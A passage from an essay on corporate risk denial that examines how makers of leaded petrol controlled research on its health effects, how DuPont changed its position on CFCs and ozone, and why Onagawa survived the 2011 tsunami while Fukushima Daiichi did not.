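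These findings don't rule out denial. A logger can call his job dangerous and still underestimate how dangerous it is, and Viscusi says people tend to underestimate large risks. Workers also know less about diseases that develop slowly than about accidents. And if frightened workers quit, a survey of those who remain will miss them.

Viscusi also argues that employers pay extra for dangerous work, which they would not have to do if workers were unaware of the danger. This claim is more controversial. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to labour, objects that the theory assumes full employment and a market in which no worker would prefer another job he is qualified to do. *Risk without reward* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, supports the economist Peter Dorman, who has long called the evidence for this extra pay unsound. It also relays Dorman's complaint that the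 economists who reviewed his paper thought the opposite, that existing studies understated the extra pay.

Even if Viscusi is right about workers, managers have less experience to go on when judging the risk of a rare catastrophe. A plant with 100 full-time workers and forty disabling injuries per million hours has about eight such injuries a year, so everyone knows somebody who has been hurt. By contrast, if the true risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, managers had a 79% chance of seeing no loss in the first 24 flights. A manager who believed the risk was 1 in 100,000 would then have seen nothing to contradict him unless he paid attention to the O-rings.

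## Leaded petrol: an industry that controlled the research on its own product

An accident could prove the Shuttle's managers wrong, but lead from petrol harms people gradually, so the damage was likely to go unnoticed unless scientists looked for it. For about forty years, the companies that sold the lead funded nearly all of that research.

### A penny's worth per gallon

Early car engines "knocked" when the fuel burned too abruptly, which limited how far engineers could compress the fuel and how efficient they could make the engine. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors (GM) in Ohio found that adding two to four grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock for about a penny. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005), a history of the additive, reports that Midgley expected to capture a fifth of the petrol market and make 3 cents a gallon,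 or about $36 million a year.

Several scientists warned GM about leaded petrol before it went on sale. Charles Kraus, who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". When the US Public Health Service asked whether it might endanger the public, Midgley replied that GM had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". GM began selling the fuel two months later, in February 1923. In 1924, it set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to market it. Their partner DuPont, which later made chlorofluorocarbons, also manufactured the additive.

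The additive killed quickly in concentrated form. Seven workers died at GM's and DuPont's plants between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. In October 1924, men at Standard's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began having convulsions and snatching at imaginary insects, and five died. DuPont engineers who visited the refinery a month earlier had found its precautions "grossly inadequate". A supervisor publicly suggested that the men had gone insane from overwork. Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands in front of reporters, sniffed a bottle of it for a minute, and blamed the victims for ignoring instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

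### One day in Washington

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for 20 May 1925, and the makers suspended sales. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), Cumming told the participants that no federal law let his agency control such a substance, even if it proved harmful. The agency had also lacked the money to study the additive, so the Bureau of Mines had tested exhaust fumes on animals. GM's contract with the bureau let the company control the results and when they were released. The bureau called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust collect in them.

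Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated at the conference that a person in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead a day. He cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Kovarik notes in *The Ethyl conflict & the media* that Henderson had wrongly assumed, in the confusion after Bayway, that the public would be breathing the undiluted additive. But his main prediction, in a speech that April quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, was that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone recognised the danger.

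City health officers found no evidence that leaded petrol caused harm. Those in Detroit had interviewed 170 people who had handled the fuel for an average of 11 months, and found no illness that they could connect with it. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that this evidence was worth little, because neither workers nor ordinary doctors would recognise mild lead poisoning. The sample was also too small to rule out a true rate as high as about 1.7%, which would mean some 13,000 cases among the 767,000 drivers, garage hands and filling-station workers whom Burnham counted as exposed.

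Speakers at the conference also proposed two opposite rules for acting under this uncertainty. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health at Columbia, wanted manufacturers to show beyond doubt that a possibly dangerous chemical was harmless before they sold it. Robert Kehoe, a young physician who worked for the makers, promised that they would stop selling leaded petrol at once if somebody showed an actual hazard. Until then, he said, they could not discard something so valuable on the basis of opinions. Later writers called this the Kehoe rule, under which a product stays on sale until its critics prove that it does harm.

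Cumming then appointed a committee of medical experts, who had about seven months to do their work. They reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in two Ohio cities, which found some damaged red blood cells but no outward signs of poisoning. To estimate how much lead the public would breathe, one member, Reid Hunt, relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory, in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Hunt had privately warned GM about the additive in 1922, but he used Ethyl's figure because there was no other. Deposits build up in an engine at first but can't do so indefinitely, and independent studies in the 1960s found far more lead in city air than Hunt had expected.

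In January 1926, the committee reported "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol for the time being, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said the investigation must continue. Sales resumed under *Regulations Proposed Following the Tetra-Ethyl Lead Investigation*, which only proposed rules for the states to adopt. Independent research then stalled for four decades.

### Why nobody found the harm

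Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director while running a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the lead industry. He taught that people naturally absorb lead, that the body can get rid of it, that it is harmless below a threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. To find the threshold, he had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years, and looked for the point at which a doctor could detect symptoms. He put it at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults and 60 for children.

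This programme produced real data, but it could hardly have found the harm leaded petrol was doing. Kehoe counted only symptoms that show up in a medical examination, which would miss a child's loss of a few points of intelligence. His comparison groups were also a problem. At the 1925 conference, he argued that the lead in exposed workers' excreta meant nothing, because he had found just as much in people with no known exposure. Two other researchers immediately disputed this. One of them, Joseph Aub of Harvard, had examined bones from 26 amputations and found stored lead in only seven, mostly from people with a history of exposure.

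Kehoe was probably right that most people carried some lead, and Aub's methods may have missed small amounts. But Kehoe assumed that lead was natural in people because it was common, and harmless because it was natural. As leaded petrol spread, the "normal" people he compared his workers with were also absorbing more lead.

The Kehoe rule made all this worse. Demanding proof of harm is only fair if critics can obtain it, and the companies demanding it also employed most of the people who might have supplied it. In 1943 Randolph Byers found that 20 children with lead poisoning had behaviour problems. Industry officials offered to fund his research, then threatened to sue him when he refused. He did not continue the work. According to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*, convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces children's IQ first appeared in 1979.

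The missing research was still delaying safeguards in 1972, when the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that the official in charge struggled to find scientists who would support the rule publicly. Carl Shy, one of the first to do so, had few published studies to back him up. This is good evidence that control of research can do harm long after the original decision, because these regulators wanted to limit lead but had trouble justifying it.

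Some of the delay would have happened anyway. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* notes that laboratories could not widely measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. But an industry that wanted to know how harmful lead was could have paid for better instruments.

### A geologist and a psychiatrist

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating the samples. Once he had learned to keep it out, he saw that earlier scientists had mistaken such contamination for the natural background. In 1965, he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and he called Kehoe's threshold an opinion without evidence. Patterson lost research funding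 and nearly his job, but later work on Arctic ice and seabed sediments confirmed that lead had risen steeply since the industrial revolution.

The finding removed the basis for Kehoe's idea of a normal lead level. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (2025) puts the pre-industrial level of lead in blood at about 0.016 µg/dL, so Kehoe's threshold for children was nearly 4,000 times the natural level. Nobody could now assume that the human body was used to ordinary exposure, though the finding did not prove that such exposure was harmful.

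Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, supplied much of the evidence of harm. Blood shows mainly recent exposure, so he collected milk teeth, which store lead for years, from about 2,500 schoolchildren. After he allowed for differences such as social class, children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance. *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* adds that the children in his 1979 study had no clinical signs of poisoning. A scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and a law firm representing Ethyl later prompted a federal inquiry into his work. Both cases ended in his favour. Researchers in other countries found similar results, and *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005) pooled data from several of their studies and found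 no threshold for harm.

By then leaded petrol had almost disappeared from American roads, only partly because of these findings. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut other exhaust gases by 90%. GM preferred to do this with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them, so the company now had a reason to want leaded petrol gone. It also no longer profited from the additive, having sold its share of Ethyl in 1962.

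The EPA issued its rules in 1973, when the average gallon contained 2.2 grams of lead. Ethyl sued and won at first, but in 1976 the full appeals court upheld the rules and decided that the EPA could act as a precaution, without proof of harm. That was close to the opposite of the Kehoe rule. The limit fell to 0.1 grams a gallon in 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles followed in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

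### The size of the harm

Between 1976 and 1980, government staff took blood from a representative sample of Americans for the second National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES II). Nearly 80% of the young children tested had more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood, and 99.8% had more than 5. The average for children under six fell 78%, from 16.5 µg/dL when unleaded pumps first appeared to 3.6 by 1996. Levels fell so fast during NHANES II that later researchers analysed each year separately.

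Lead also came from paint, pipes and soldered food cans, and some of those sources were shrinking too. But blood lead rose and fell with petrol lead in many countries, and the timing differed between countries, so petrol probably explains most of the change.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to childhood lead exposure. They used blood tests from 11,616 children aged one to five, taken in national surveys from 1976 to 2016. Nobody had tested a representative sample of children before 1976, so they estimated blood lead levels back to 1940 from the relationship between blood lead and leaded petrol consumption between 1976 and 1993. Then they sorted each year's children into seven bands of blood lead, multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that Lanphear's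 pooled data implied, and added up the results.

The total loss was 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, 5.9 points on average. In early childhood, more than 170 million Americans had had at least 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, the official level of concern in 2015.

The total is less certain than it looks. McFarland and colleagues report it to the last digit with no margin of error, but the worst-affected groups were born before 1976, so their blood lead is a projection. If lead from petrol took years to build up in soil, the relationship between petrol use and blood lead may have been different in the 1950s. The IQ figures come from studies that compared children with more and less lead, which cannot rule out the effects of every other difference between them. The true loss could also be higher, because a single blood test misses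 exposure that lasts throughout childhood. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* (2026) attributes the whole loss to leaded petrol, but the estimate covers lead from every source.

Even if the total were half as large, the harm would be enormous, though almost impossible to notice in any one child. Besides the damage to intelligence, lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-down, according to an estimate in a 1985 EPA study cited by Type Investigations (2000).

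### Whether Kehoe believed it

Kehoe was arguably sincere, at least at the start. At the 1925 conference, he said that his data were not "conclusive in any way" and asked for more work, which would be odd for a propagandist. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's paper forty years later, he called it woefully ignorant but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Someone hiding the truth would more likely have tried to stop its publication.

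But Kehoe's belief was convenient, and it may not have started with him. A Standard Oil executive recalled that Midgley, who hired Kehoe, had said "from the outset" that everybody takes in lead and that only the balance between intake and output matters. Kehoe also knew how easily a comparison group could be contaminated, because the control animals in one of his early experiments had absorbed lead after the company put returned cans of additive in the same room. Yet in 1966, with his funding and methods hardly changed since 1925, he told the Senate that his results were "definitive". He probably believed in his threshold throughout, but by the 1960s his position was risk denial because the evidence no longer justified his confidence.

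The executives' statements about alternatives are much harder to defend. In April 1925, Midgley told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could stop engine knock. Three years earlier, he had written that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce it, and in internal memos he called alcohol the fuel of the future. Four months after the conference, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Midgley's superior, Charles Kettering, that benzene blends were as good as Ethyl or better. This was strategic denial about the need for the product rather than its danger.

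### What a franker industry might have sold

Motorists were already buying the alternatives. Howard told the conference that benzene blends had made up 70% of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923. Ethanol stopped the knock in blends of 10–20%, and a Commerce Department report from the week before the conference described its routine use in about two dozen industrial countries. Refiners were also learning to make petrol that knocked less without any additive.

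None of these was an easy replacement. Benzene is also poisonous, and Howard pointed out that it causes a dangerous anaemia. Ethanol was safer but hard to supply in the quantities needed. Midgley's 1923 forecast implies a national market of about 6 billion gallons of petrol a year, so a 10% blend would have required 600 million gallons of alcohol at a time when Prohibition had closed the distilleries to ordinary trade. Ford, a rival of GM, put the cost of making alcohol at 10 to 20 cents a gallon. At that price, the alcohol in a 10% blend would have cost one or two cents per gallon of fuel, partly offset by the petrol it replaced, which would not have been ruinous. The makers probably objected mainly because they could not control alcohol as they controlled tetraethyl lead, and would have earned less from it. Lead was harder to replace in aircraft. A Navy officer told the conference that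 leaded fuel was the only satisfactory one he had, and small propeller planes still use it.

A franker industry would therefore have had the same commercial reasons to sell lead. But it might have taken more precautions, as the makers' treatment of the danger to their own workers suggests. They privately accepted that the concentrated additive was deadly, and after workers died they supplied gas masks and stopped sending cans of it to filling stations. They denied that exhaust fumes were a danger to the public and took no comparable precautions for decades. This fits the claim that denial prevents safeguards, but denial may not explain the whole difference, because reporters and state officials were also pressing the makers about the workers, whose deaths nobody could overlook.

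Honesty from the industry would probably not have been enough to keep lead out of petrol in 1926. But with that honesty, someone might well have measured the lead in city air and in children as sales grew, which is roughly what the committee had asked for. Alternatives to lead were improving, and a warning in the 1940s would have come before the children with the largest losses were born.

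## Chlorofluorocarbons: an industry that changed its position

The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) spent about twelve years disputing that their product was dangerous, then accepted that it was. DuPont, the largest of them, had the same product, the same main rivals and many of the same managers before and after the change, so we can compare what it did under each attitude. We can't make this comparison for leaded petrol, because the companies that sold it defended it until regulators banned it.

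### How chlorine destroys ozone

Thomas Midgley, the engineer behind leaded petrol, also led the General Motors team that developed CFCs in the late 1920s. CFCs were much safer than earlier refrigerants because they don't burn or poison people. DuPont sold them as Freon, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and blow foam.

CFCs react with hardly anything in the lower atmosphere. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out in 1974 what would happen to them next. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone:

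Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

The resulting chlorine monoxide soon meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own:

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. According to Salem Press, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had already shown that chlorine from rocket exhaust could break down ozone, so part of the argument had support from the start. But nobody had yet measured any thinning of the ozone layer.

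### A promise with a condition

In 1972, before Molina and Rowland published, DuPont helped set up a joint fund through which 19 companies paid university and government scientists to study what CFCs did in the atmosphere. DuPont spent an average of about $1 million a year on atmospheric science over the following decade. Unlike the makers of leaded petrol, these companies never controlled most of the research on their product.

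In 1975 DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. The promise did not specify how much ozone loss would count or who would judge the evidence. Meanwhile, *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports, the company told Congress that it was safe to wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

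*Du Pont*, a hostile account by the environmental group Greenpeace, quotes DuPont's chairman as calling the theory "a load of rubbish" in a trade magazine that year. The quotation is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the chairman had already rejected the theory while his company was asking others to wait for the evidence.

Consumers and manufacturers acted before federal regulators did. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would drop CFCs from its aerosols, and others followed. Federal agencies then banned most aerosols containing CFCs, and the last stage of the ban took effect in April 1979, according to Singer (2023). DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. DuPont's managers came to believe that activists had frightened the public into a policy the science did not support.

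DuPont was right in 1979 when it said that nobody had detected any ozone depletion and that the forecasts were uncertain. Around 1980, the National Academy of Sciences predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but it cut the figure to between 2% and 4% in its 1982 and 1983 reports. DuPont came closer to risk denial when it concluded that further rules were unnecessary, because that treated an uncertain danger as negligible.

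### The substitutes DuPont put aside

DuPont had begun looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified a compound called HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. HFC-134a contains no chlorine and later became the standard coolant in car air conditioners. But in the early 1980s DuPont stopped funding the work.

Estimates of how much it had spent by then differ widely. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, whereas other figures suggest $3–4 million a year. These figures may not cover the same spending, and the total is less clear than the fact that spending rose and then fell.

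| Period | DuPont's public position | Spending on substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–79 | Promises to stop if evidence shows harm, and opposes rules until then | $3–4 million a year, or about $14 million a year on Falkner's figure |
| Early 1980s | Opposes further rules | None |
| Around 1986 | Supports a worldwide limit | About $5 million |
| 1988 | Announces an end to production | Over $30 million |
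| 1989 | Prepares to replace CFCs | Over $45 million |

DuPont disputed the danger both in the late 1970s, when it was paying for this research, and in the early 1980s, when it was not, so its public attitude can't explain why the research stopped. The threat of regulation had changed much more. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, had little interest in new rules, and the public had largely lost interest once CFCs disappeared from aerosols.

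Managers could also have concluded from the academy's lower forecasts that substitutes were unnecessary, but the timing is uncertain. Greenpeace says DuPont suspended the research once Reagan took office. If that means 1981, the decision came before the reassuring reports, when the academy's latest forecast was still a 16% loss. Maxwell and Briscoe cite both the science and the politics but give no exact date.

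Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, gave a commercial reason for cancelling the research. The substitutes cost more, so customers would not buy them while CFCs remained on sale. This is plausible, and an executive worried about CFCs would have faced the same problem. But a company that took the danger seriously would also have expected regulation to return eventually, and might have kept a small programme going to prepare for it. Denial probably made the research easier to cancel, even if it was not the main reason.

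The interruption mattered because substitutes take years to bring to market. Joseph Glas, the director of DuPont's Freon division, wrote in 1986 that with the right incentives the company could introduce them in volume in about five years. It would need that time to test them for toxicity, build factories and adapt customers' equipment. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in March 1988 company officials still thought substitutes for the main uses were at least five years away.

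Once DuPont was spending heavily, it moved faster than that. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone* reported that by September 1988 the company planned to start commercial production of a replacement for CFC-12, the main refrigerant, in 1990. ACHR News' *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants* dates DuPont's first new refrigerant blends to 1991. If DuPont had started the five years of work in 1980, it might have had a substitute ready by 1985. Few customers would have paid extra for it without a rule, but a finished product would have made a rule much easier to defend.

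### Two changes of position

In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Forecasters had expected a slight thinning over many decades. In the very cold polar air, reactions on cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone quickly, and the forecasters' models had left these reactions out. At first, though, scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible.

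DuPont changed its position before this question was settled. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence in light of new production figures. Growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American aerosol market. Using models much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, they found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its current level, and senior managers agreed. That September, DuPont announced its support for an international agreement "to limit world-wide CFC emissions".

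Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. According to a Clinton White House summary, the treaty initially required countries to freeze CFC production at the 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998, with a ten-year delay for developing countries that used few CFCs. DuPont supported the treaty but still held that the evidence justified only a limit on CFCs. When senators urged the company in early 1988 to stop making them, it replied that severe cuts would be unwarranted.

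Within weeks, DuPont had decided to stop making CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. It also confirmed the link between chlorine and the Antarctic ozone hole, which aircraft measurements had established the previous autumn. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed told the head of the Freon division that DuPont would have to end nearly all CFC production, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* put the company's CFC sales at $600 million a year, about a quarter of the world's supply.

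### Evidence, regulation or profit

DuPont attributed the decision to the science. Glas wrote in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's views had evolved with the best available information. Another official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The speed of the reversal supports this account, since DuPont had defended its earlier position only weeks before. But managers had already spent two years thinking about the business consequences, so they had little need to discuss them that week. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the turning point was 1986, and that the trends panel only hastened a change DuPont had already begun.

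New evidence is a weaker explanation for DuPont's announcement in 1986, when the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. European producers had access to the same science and pictures of the hole, so if evidence alone had persuaded DuPont, it should have persuaded them too. Instead, they distrusted the announcement and accepted limits reluctantly, insisting on room for growth. The French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. DuPont had a staff atmospheric scientist whose advice reached senior managers, which may have helped, but it also had more to fear from its own government than the European producers did.

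The EPA formally found in 1980 that CFCs were dangerous. The campaign group NRDC sued the agency for failing to act on this finding, and NRDC's own account, *Clean Air Warrior*, says that a settlement required the EPA to decide about domestic production by 1986. By then EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. Steed and the director of the Alliance both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while their European competitors kept selling. DuPont therefore had good reason to prefer a treaty that bound everyone, and to want mild terms. It asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten.

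The commercial explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from a ban. Its CFC business made an after-tax profit of about 3% of sales in the early 1980s, so $600 million of sales would bring in only $18 million a year, in a company with total sales of about $30 billion. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and they were so hard to make that few competitors could follow. Even if customers bought half as much at five times the price, revenue would be two and a half times as high. Dialogue Earth adds that DuPont applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the treaty was signed, and that the head of its Freon division spoke in 1988 of "a billion-pound market".

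But DuPont had its patented process in 1980 and opposed regulation anyway. It could not sell the expensive substitute until governments restricted the cheap product. Profit was not assured either. The company had invested more than $500 million in alternatives by 1993, equal to nearly 28 years of profits from the old business at the rate above. The electronics industry switched to water-based cleaning, or to processes that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Small companies also joined what The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* called "a very hot race". One of them, Petroferm in Florida, was developing its own solvent. Congress later taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs.

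Expected regulation best explains why the industry changed its position. It accounts for the way research on substitutes started in the 1970s, stopped in the early 1980s and resumed in the mid-1980s, and it gave the substitutes a market. But the scientific evidence, first Molina and Rowland's theory and then the ozone hole, did much to create that expectation. The evidence also best explains why the industry moved so quickly in March 1988.

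In 1986 DuPont's scientists and managers agreed that growth in CFCs was dangerous, but spending on substitutes rose sharply only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. Before the treaty, recognising the danger had led only to a modest research programme and a request for a slow transition.

DuPont's behaviour after 1988 is further evidence that its attitude to risk followed its commercial interests. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the phase-out of CFCs, which the company was abandoning. Yet in 1990 it had resisted limits on HCFCs, substitutes that contain chlorine and do some damage to ozone. DuPont was selling HCFCs and hoped they would meet up to 40% of future demand. Falkner notes that industry and government officials largely ignored scientists who warned as early as 1988 that the most common HCFC might soon be unacceptable. DuPont had a reasonable argument,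 since some HCFCs did less than 2% as much damage as CFC-12 and customers without them might have kept using CFCs. Still, whether it stressed the risks of delay or of haste matched its commercial interest in each product.

Even so, Falkner says that DuPont's announcement in 1986 broke up the industry's united front against international limits. Once the makers conceded that they could develop substitutes within about five years, opponents of a phase-out lost one of their best arguments. Regulators alone could not easily have made the case that substitutes were feasible, because they depended on the chemical companies to know what was technically possible. This is fairly good evidence that denial by builders can hold back outside checks, whatever DuPont's reasons for changing its position.

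### A world without the treaty

The original treaty would only have halved production. In London in 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the United States brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said the American government had asked it to.

Newman, Oman and colleagues used a computer model to estimate what the controls had prevented (*What would have happened to the ozone layer*, 2009). The model calculated chemistry, sunlight and winds together, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes its circulation, which affects how fast ozone disappears. In their "world avoided" scenario, production of CFCs and other ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year from 1974 to 2065. They compared this scenario with a simulation of the future under the actual controls and with one that held chlorine at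 its 1960 level.

By 2020, the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Scientists usually define the Antarctic ozone hole as the area with fewer than 220 Dobson units of ozone overhead. The global average fell below that level shortly before 2040 and reached about 110 by 2065. Over the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere declined slowly until about 2052, then fell almost to zero within six years as the air became cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

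A simpler model with different chemistry and winds gave similar global ozone losses after 2000, which lends some support to the physics. The assumption about production is more doubtful. Growth of 3% a year is low compared with the 12–17% a year seen before 1974, but over 91 years it multiplies production nearly fifteenfold. The scenario also assumes that nobody ever warned about CFCs and that governments did nothing even as the ozone layer disappeared. But consumers had abandoned CFC aerosols years before DuPont changed its position, and the hole would have alarmed people whatever DuPont said. The simulation therefore measures the value of the discovery and everything that followed from it, and only an unknown share of that value is due to DuPont's reversal.

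HFC-134a, one of the replacements, spares the ozone layer but is a powerful greenhouse gas. But CFCs are greenhouse gases too, and Newman and colleagues estimate very roughly that unrestricted CFC growth would have added 0.25°C of warming by 2010.

If countries keep to the treaty, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme. Recovery is slow because CFCs, including those sold while companies still disputed the danger, stay in the air for decades.

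## Nuclear power: Fukushima Daiichi, Onagawa and the belief in absolute safety

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan sent a tsunami into two nuclear plants about 120 km apart. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi, which belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). All three reactors shut down safely at Onagawa, which was closer to the earthquake and belonged to a smaller company, Tohoku Electric. The two plants allow a comparison between companies in the same business, under the same regulator and facing the same tsunami, whereas the DuPont comparison is of one company before and after 1986.

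### Two plants, one tsunami

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps have to keep cooling it, and most of those pumps need electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake cut off outside power and diesel generators took over. The tsunami then disabled nearly all the generators and flooded the switchboards that distributed their power. Over the next few days, the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

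The most obvious difference between the plants was the height of the ground they stood on. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, by two Tohoku Electric engineers, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012), gives the successive wave estimates for Onagawa. The figures for Fukushima Daiichi come from TEPCO and court records, except for the height of the actual wave, which was up to 15 metres according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025).

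| | Onagawa | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Ground height at the reactors | 14.8 m | 10 m (Units 1–4), 13 m (Units 5–6) |
| Wave expected when the plant was designed | about 3 m | 3.1 m |
| Estimate by the standard method of 2002 | 13.6 m | 5.7 m |
| Highest internal estimate before 2011 | 13.6 m | 15.7 m |
| Actual wave | about 13 m | up to 15 m |

Both companies at first expected a wave of about 3 metres and built well above it. TEPCO's margin of 7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi was too small, while Tohoku Electric's margin of nearly 12 metres at Onagawa was only just enough. *地震・津波被災を乗り越えた女川原子力発電所* (Obonai and Watanabe, 2015) reports that the earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by about a metre, so the wave stopped only some 80 centimetres below it.

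Even so, some water got in. It broke the lid of a box housing a tide gauge, ran along a trench into the basement of a building beside the Unit 2 reactor, and disabled two of that unit's three diesel generators. A watertight door protected the pumps that cooled the third. One external power line had also survived the earthquake. Onagawa therefore escaped because of several safeguards and some luck, as well as its height.

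### Why Onagawa was higher

Popular accounts credit Yanosuke Hirai, a Tohoku Electric executive who supposedly insisted on 14.8 metres when nobody else would. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014), his influence was broader. He was vice president from 1960 to 1975, joined a coastal research association because he worried about natural disasters, and argued so forcefully for safety that the company developed a strong safety culture.

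Sasagawa and Hirata credit a committee of nine experts in civil engineering, geophysics and other fields, which Tohoku Electric brought together in 1968. The company already favoured a height of about 15 metres after comparing several options, and wanted to know whether this would be safe. Old documents and interviews with residents pointed to a wave of about 3 metres. The experts warned that an earthquake further south than those of 1896 and 1933 might send a higher wave to Onagawa, as the earthquakes of 869 and 1611 might have done. They agreed that about 15 metres would be enough.

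The story of one man against everyone else is therefore doubtful, and tsunamis may not have been the only reason for choosing 15 metres. But the company did ask people to consider tsunamis worse than those in the recent record, and it continued to do so. In the 1980s its employees looked for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai Plain, between the two plants, and estimated that the water had reached about 3 km inland. A computer simulation of the 1611 tsunami raised the expected wave at Onagawa to 9.1 metres, and the company reinforced the slope below the plant with concrete.

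NucNet's *Safety Culture Protected Japan’s Onagawa Nuclear Station, Researchers Say* reports that TEPCO cut the Fukushima Daiichi site down from 35 metres to 10, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump up seawater for cooling.

Local history explains part of the contrast. Tsunamis had devastated the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, so a designer there did not have to be unusually cautious to worry about them. TEPCO's staff found no records or watermarks of a giant wave at their site. But Tohoku Electric's researchers published their findings from the Sendai Plain in 1990, so TEPCO had two decades to investigate the risk to its own stretch of coast.

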